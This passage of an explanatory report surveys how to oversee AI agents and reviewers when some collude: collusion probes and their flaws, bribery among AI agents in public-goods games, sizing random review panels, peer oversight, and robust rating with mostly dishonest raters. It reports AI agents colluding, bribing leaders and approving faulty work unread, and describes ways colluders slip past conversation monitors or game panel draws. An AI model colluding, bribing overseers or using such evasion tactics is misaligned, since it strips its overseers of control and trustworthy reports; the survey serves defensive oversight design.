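Erasing the agents' memory worked, but it also erased anything useful they had learned. Erasing only part of it usually failed. The most attractive remedy was to remove the message limit, which let the agents follow the rule. They then began reading the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

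That result should worry a company that tells 20 reviewers to read all 100,000 code changes carefully. The reviewers can't read that many, so they will approve some unread. Most of those will turn out to be fine, and the reviewers will come to think that reading is unnecessary. They could at least follow a rule to read 2,000 changes properly.

### Do collusion monitors detect collusion?

Some researchers try to detect collusion by applying small classifiers, called probes, to a model's internal activity. Published probes have separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that these results are much less impressive than they look.

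In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused. Given one colluder and one refuser, a published probe scored the colluder higher only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Their own best probe did so every time, but this fell to 61% when they removed the instruction from the model's input.

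Such tests have two other flaws. Some score a group's discussion after its final vote, which is too late to prevent the decision, and by then the votes alone are enough to identify most successful collusion. Others compare probes with monitors that read only the public conversation, although in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's secret aim before the vote.

Probes still have some promise. When agents with identical instructions chose for themselves whether to collude, a probe ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time, even with the instruction removed. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts. If one group in 1,000 colluded, a company monitoring 100,000 groups would catch 45 of the 100 colluding groups and wrongly flag 999 others. These alarms could help people decide which groups to investigate, but they couldn't justify a penalty by themselves.

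### When disclosure backfires

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested whether publishing what overseers do prevents bribery, using 4,320 games played by groups of five AI agents. In each of 15 rounds, agents received ten points and decided how much to put into a shared fund that benefited everyone. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and they could offer the leader points.

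Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were open to bribery. When told only to maximise their own earnings, they fined agents who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, or 1.8 points if the agent had offered a payment. Leaders told to put the group first also favoured agents who offered payments, though their fines were lower overall. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes, but some of their leaders fined so heavily that the group still lost money.

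In some games, everyone could see past contributions, offers and fines. This disclosure had mixed effects in ordinary groups. The researchers then added an agent that never contributed and offered the leader one point each round. With this agent present, disclosure lowered group earnings by 4% to 15% in five of the six combinations of model and leader instructions, and made no significant difference in the sixth. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, the others saw that bribery worked, and their offers rose at least ninefold. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents didn't copy the bribes, but they contributed less under two of the three kinds of leader.

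Published information can also help colluders coordinate. Idowu and colleagues describe how container shipping companies signalled price rises to one another through public announcements, until the European Commission made them stop publishing their planned increases.

These cases are a reason to be careful about who sees the records, but not to keep them secret from everyone. The agents in the bribery games could watch a corrupt leader but couldn't remove one. A principal who can dismiss the leader might make much better use of the same information, although the experiment didn't test that.

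## How many honest overseers are enough?

A company can rarely be sure that it has removed every motive for collusion, so it also needs to know how many dishonest overseers its oversight can tolerate. The limit can be well under half of the overseers or nearly all of them, depending on how the company combines their verdicts and how much the principal checks.

### Panels drawn at random

Suppose that a company draws review panels at random from a large pool, and that a share *b* of the pool is dishonest and acts together. If the majority decides, the colluders control any panel on which they hold more than half of the seats. For a panel with an odd number of seats, *v*, the probability of this is

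Σ C(*v*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*v* − *j*), summed from *j* = (*v* + 1)/2 to *v*

where C(*v*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* seats out of *v*. With 20% dishonest and three seats, it is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10%. The table also shows how many changes a company could cover with 2,000 readings.

| Seats on the panel | Changes covered | Colluders' control if 20% are dishonest | If 40% are | If 60% are |
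|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 667 | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 182 | 1.2% | 25% | 75% |
| 21 | 95 | 0.1% | 17% | 83% |

Larger panels are safer only if most of the pool is honest, and they reduce the number of changes that can be reviewed. When 20% of reviewers are dishonest, going from three seats to eleven cuts the risk of a dishonest majority to about a ninth, but the software company then covers 182 changes instead of 667. In a small pool, the risk can disappear. If four of the company's 20 reviewers collude, a panel of nine always has an honest majority.

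Colluders also benefit from honest mistakes, so they don't always need a majority. Suppose honest reviewers catch 80% of defects and 20% of the pool deliberately approves a particular defective change. A panel of three, deciding by majority vote, then rejects the change 70% of the time, compared with 90% if everyone were honest. A panel of eleven rejects it 83% of the time instead of 99%.

These figures assume that colluders neither know nor influence who reviews what. A contractor who could see each panel in advance could hold back a harmful change until friends had two of the three seats, which would take about ten draws on average. Withdrawing and resubmitting the change would work just as well if each submission got a new panel. The company should draw the panel only after the contractor has submitted the change, keep its members secret until they have voted, and send any resubmission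 to the same panel. With AI overseers, it should also draw from a list of different models rather than running copies, because a supplier could otherwise fill the pool with copies of one model.

### Giving several overseers the power to stop harm

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* counts the agents who could have prevented a harmful outcome, rather than counting votes. An agent is *responsible* for the outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has *peer k-oversight* if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Under peer (*k* + 1)-oversight, *k* colluders can't cause harm unless an honest agent fails to use its power to stop them.

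The paper's example has six factories on the shores of three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. The factories act in turn. One AI agent, Pink, controls the first three, and another, Purple, controls the last three, which border the same pairs of lakes in the same order.

Either agent alone can save the fish. Pink can put one load in each lake, after which no lake can end up with more than three loads. Purple can send each load to the lake that the matching earlier factory didn't use, so that every lake gets two loads. Both agents are therefore responsible if fish die, and a single rogue agent can't kill the fish.

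No division of control achieves this in a smaller version with three factories, where two loads are enough to kill the fish. If the first factory uses lake A and the second uses lake C, the third borders only those two lakes, so its load will kill the fish in one of them. The second factory's one bad choice made the harm inevitable. In general, *k*-oversight is possible only if every path from the start of the process to harm includes at least *k* avoidable bad choices. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that tests for this condition and, where *k*-oversight is possible, divides control among just *k* agents.

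A company that lets one person release a change has no protection against that person. It gets two-oversight if two people must approve the change in turn and either can stop it. In a majority vote, if three people vote at the same time and all approve a harmful change, none of them could have stopped it alone, so nobody is responsible in this sense.

However, a dishonest overseer who can stop harmful changes can usually block sound ones too. The definition also covers only what overseers can do. A reviewer who misses a security hole can stop the change but sees no reason to.

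### Finding the honest group when most raters lie

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies whether a principal can still find good work when most raters are unreliable. In its model, raters score items between 0 and 1. A share *α* of the raters is reliable, and the rest may do anything, including conspire with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The principal wants the best share *β* of the items and accepts a selection whose average quality is up to *ε* below that of the true best.

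Suppose each of 100,000 outputs is either good or bad, and at least 10,000 are good. A principal who wants the best 10% with an *ε* of 0.1 gets 10,000 outputs, of which up to 1,000 may be bad. That could be acceptable for choosing training examples, but it would be a poor way to approve code that might let intruders in.

The method has three stages:

1. Each rater receives a small random selection of items. The procedure gives every rater the same small chance of getting each item, then trims the load of any rater or item with more than twice the intended number of ratings.
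2. A program looks for large groups of raters whose scores fit a common ranking.
3. The principal rates a random sample of items and uses those ratings to find the group to trust.

The second stage is difficult because the ratings are sparse. If each rater scores 100 of 100,000 items, two raters have only 0.1 items in common on average, so comparing them directly reveals almost nothing. The program therefore puts all the ratings in one table, with a row for each rater and most of the cells blank. It tries to mark each rater's favourite items so that the marks fit the known scores and form few distinct patterns across the rows. The reliable raters' rows should look alike because they roughly agree about which items are best.

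The program also limits how many favourites each row can have. Without the limit, a spammer could gain extra influence by praising half the items when only a tenth are good.

If 20% of the raters are reliable, they form a group of at least that size, and at most five separate groups can be that large. The principal therefore only has to work out which of a few groups to believe, rather than judge every rater.

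### Why the principal has to rate something

Suppose 400 of 1,000 raters are honest and prefer outputs 1 to 100. Another 400 conspire to prefer outputs 501 to 600 and imitate the honest raters' habits, including how often those raters disagree with one another. The last 200 rate at random. The table of ratings contains two equally large and equally consistent groups, and no analysis of the table can show which one is honest.

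This is why the principal's own ratings are needed when honest raters are not a majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about data in general. Even when half of a dataset is genuine, the fake half can be a shifted copy of it. Without trusted data, a program can at best produce a short list of candidate answers. It can then use trusted data to identify the right one, and the amount it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

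The principal can choose between two groups with very few ratings. Suppose the principal rates outputs on which the two groups give opposite verdicts, and the honest group's verdict matches the principal's 80% of the time. After nine such ratings, there is a 98% probability that the group that matched more often is the honest one.

Steinhardt and colleagues have the principal rate last, so colluders can't adjust their answers to match the principal's. This is an advantage over planted test items, which colluders could warn one another about. Having the principal rate last also works for tasks where nobody can write an answer key in advance.

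### What the bounds demand

With *n* outputs and *m* raters, and no more raters than outputs, the method succeeds with high probability if the numbers of ratings are at least of the order of

each rater: (1 / (*βα*³*ε*⁴)) × (*n*/*m*)

principal: 1 / (*βε*²)

These expressions leave out constants and logarithms. Neither expression grows with the number of outputs as long as the number of raters grows in proportion, even when most of the raters may be lying. The table shows their values when there are as many raters as outputs.

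| Honest raters (*α*) | Share of outputs wanted (*β*) | Tolerated loss of quality (*ε*) | Ratings by the principal | Ratings by each rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 137,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 800,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 12,500,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 250 | 50,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 50 | 10,000 |

The principal's share of the work is demanding but realistic. A random sample of 1,000 outputs includes about 100 from any list that covers a tenth of all outputs, and 100 ratings are enough to estimate the list's average quality to within about 0.1. Rating 1,000 outputs at ten minutes each would take a month of full-time work. Including the logarithm raises the number of ratings to about 5,300.

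Steinhardt and colleagues also show that the principal can't do much better when *α* is no larger than *β*. This limit doesn't apply in the example with half the raters honest, because *α* is larger than *β* there. If the ratings pointed clearly to two rival lists, the principal could perhaps rate 100 outputs from each and finish after 200 ratings.

The theorem guarantees nothing for a company the size of the software company, because it requires more ratings than the reviewers could give. Even with 100,000 reviewers, each would have to rate 800,000 changes. The company produces only 100,000 changes a month, and a reviewer who reads 100 a month would need 667 years to rate 800,000. The company has only 20 reviewers, which multiplies the requirement by 5,000, to four billion ratings each.

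The figure of 800,000 is the product of 10 for *β*, 8 for *α* and 10,000 for *ε*, so it comes mostly from the demand for precision and little from dishonesty. Steinhardt and colleagues think the true requirement is probably much lower. They suggest that a bound of about log(1/*α*) / (min(*α*, *β*) × *ε*²) might be possible, which would be roughly 700 ratings per rater in this example, but they don't prove it. Results on the related problem of finding hidden groups in a network don't close the gap between the proven and suggested bounds. The method of Charikar and colleagues needs a number of links per member that grows with 1/*α*³, and *Resilience* (2017) shows that about 1/*α*² is enough in principle. With half the raters honest, that only halves the number.

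### Much less work, under stronger assumptions

The workload is much lower if honest raters never make mistakes and the correct verdicts follow a rule that a program can learn from examples. Under these assumptions, *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that needs on the order of 1/*α* labels per rater and at most 2/*α* checks by an expert.

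When 40% of raters are honest, a single expert check is enough. If more than 60% of raters agree on an item, at least one honest rater must be among them, so their verdict is right. If no verdict has that much support, at least 40% of raters are on each side. The expert judges that one item, and the program discards everyone who got it wrong. At most 60% of the raters remain, including all the honest ones, who now make up at least two-thirds of the group, so its majority vote can be trusted.

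Part of the saving comes from choosing what to check after seeing how the raters disagree. Steinhardt and colleagues fix all assignments in advance and list this kind of adaptation as an open question for their setting.

It is unrealistic, however, to expect honest raters to be perfect. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) allows them to err, but their error rate on every item must stay below *α*/16, which is about 3% when half the raters are honest. Reviewers who miss 20% of defects far exceed that limit, and the participants who missed 61% of the silent defects exceed it by even more. There is also no known simple rule that separates defective code from sound code.

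*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that, with enough raters, a program can recover almost all the correct verdicts if more than a quarter of raters are honest and never err. Suppose each rater judges two random outputs as good or bad, which gives four possible combinations of verdicts. More than a quarter of the raters who see a given pair of outputs will report the correct combination, so at least one of the other combinations must fall below a quarter, and the program can rule it out. The program then combines many such exclusions with a fixed number of outputs whose true values it knows. If exactly a quarter of raters are honest, the others can make all four combinations equally common, and the ratings contain no information.

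In general, when each rater judges *r* outputs and honest raters err independently with probability *p*, recovery is possible if

*α* > 1 / (2 − 2*p*)^*r*

If each rater judges ten outputs and the honest ones make no errors, just over one honest rater in 1,024 is enough. With a 20% error rate, the share rises to about one in 110. But the number of raters must be on the order of *n*^*r*, where *n* is the number of outputs and *r* is the number each rater judges. For 100,000 outputs, this is ten billion raters if each judges two, and 10⁵⁰ if each judges ten. The formula is still useful as a limit on what any method could achieve, because below that share of honest raters the data may be useless however many people contribute.

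### What happens in a real rating system

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, is one of the largest systems that depend on unpaid and possibly dishonest raters. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. An algorithm publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The algorithm has no trusted ratings from a principal.

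Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the published Community Notes algorithm on simulated data, with 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings of 20,000 notes. Some raters deliberately marked down every note that deserved publication. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, the algorithm published only unhelpful notes. The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the outcome. This worked while bad raters were rare, but larger numbers of them shifted the outcome itself, so the filter no longer detected them.

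Raters who attacked only notes with a particular political slant had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes, and they did not affect the others. When honest raters were polarised or mostly chose notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough.

This shows that an honest majority of 88% can lose. It doesn't contradict the theory, because Community Notes uses a different algorithm and lets people choose what they rate. The attack on one political side cut the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published from about 20% to 1%. A company could watch for a similar drop in approvals for one team's work as a sign of an attack.

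In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) tried to make the system more robust by giving more weight to raters whose past ratings track the estimated quality of notes. They simulated attacks by altering some of 45 million real ratings. In one test, they changed the ratings of up to 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters, so that these raters voted by ideology, voted at random or always voted "helpful". When an honest rater was paired with an altered one, the honest rater had the higher weight about 96% of the time.

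Coordinated attacks were harder to resist. In another test, groups of raters with ordinary records marked down selected good notes from the other political side. The new weights reduced the damage to those notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the attack. A reputation system can identify people who consistently rate badly, but someone who rates honestly for months before giving a dishonest rating will still have a good reputation at that point.

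*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) replaced the labels of up to half of the annotators with random ones. As the number of bad annotators rose, methods that estimate each annotator's reliability beat majority voting by a wider margin. This result may not hold for colluders, because their wrong labels agree with each other, whereas random labels tend to cancel out.

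### When honest raters share a mistake

Steinhardt and colleagues assume that reliable raters make independent errors, but not that those raters are all alike. Some can be harsher than others, and their verdicts on yes-or-no questions may match the principal's only 60% of the time. That triples the possible loss of quality compared with raters who match the principal on average, and offsetting it takes 81 times as many ratings from each rater.

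Shared blind spots are a more serious problem, because extra ratings don't reduce them. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, every honest overseer gives a 1 to code with a certain kind of security hole, while a perfect judge would give it a 0. The theorem adds the largest such discrepancy to the possible loss of quality. Here that discrepancy is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The actual damage would probably be limited to the outputs with that flaw, but those could be the ones that matter most.

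Shared habits can also split the honest overseers. Suppose 60% of a company's AI overseers are honest, but half of these run on one model and half on another, and the two models give high ratings to different outputs. The honest overseers then form two groups of 30%, while the colluders form one group of 40%. For this method, *α* is closer to 30% than to 60%, and the principal's ratings become essential even though most overseers are honest.

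Researchers have made less progress on this problem than on outright dishonesty. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves guarantees for panels of 3 to 13 AI judges when some of them fail or act maliciously, but leaves correlation between judges to future work. In the Community Notes simulations, the algorithm could fail even when every rater was honest. It suppressed more than 80% of helpful notes when raters differed widely in how generous they were, and almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful when the notes were highly polarised.

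Zeng and Shen mention a survey in which more than 60% of people confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). In a table of ratings, those people would look like a large, consistent and trustworthy group, even though they weren't conspiring. A principal might well choose them if answering from memory, but would reject them after looking up the answer. The principal's ratings therefore need to come from a better method than the raters used, such as running the code, reading it for much longer or asking a specialist.
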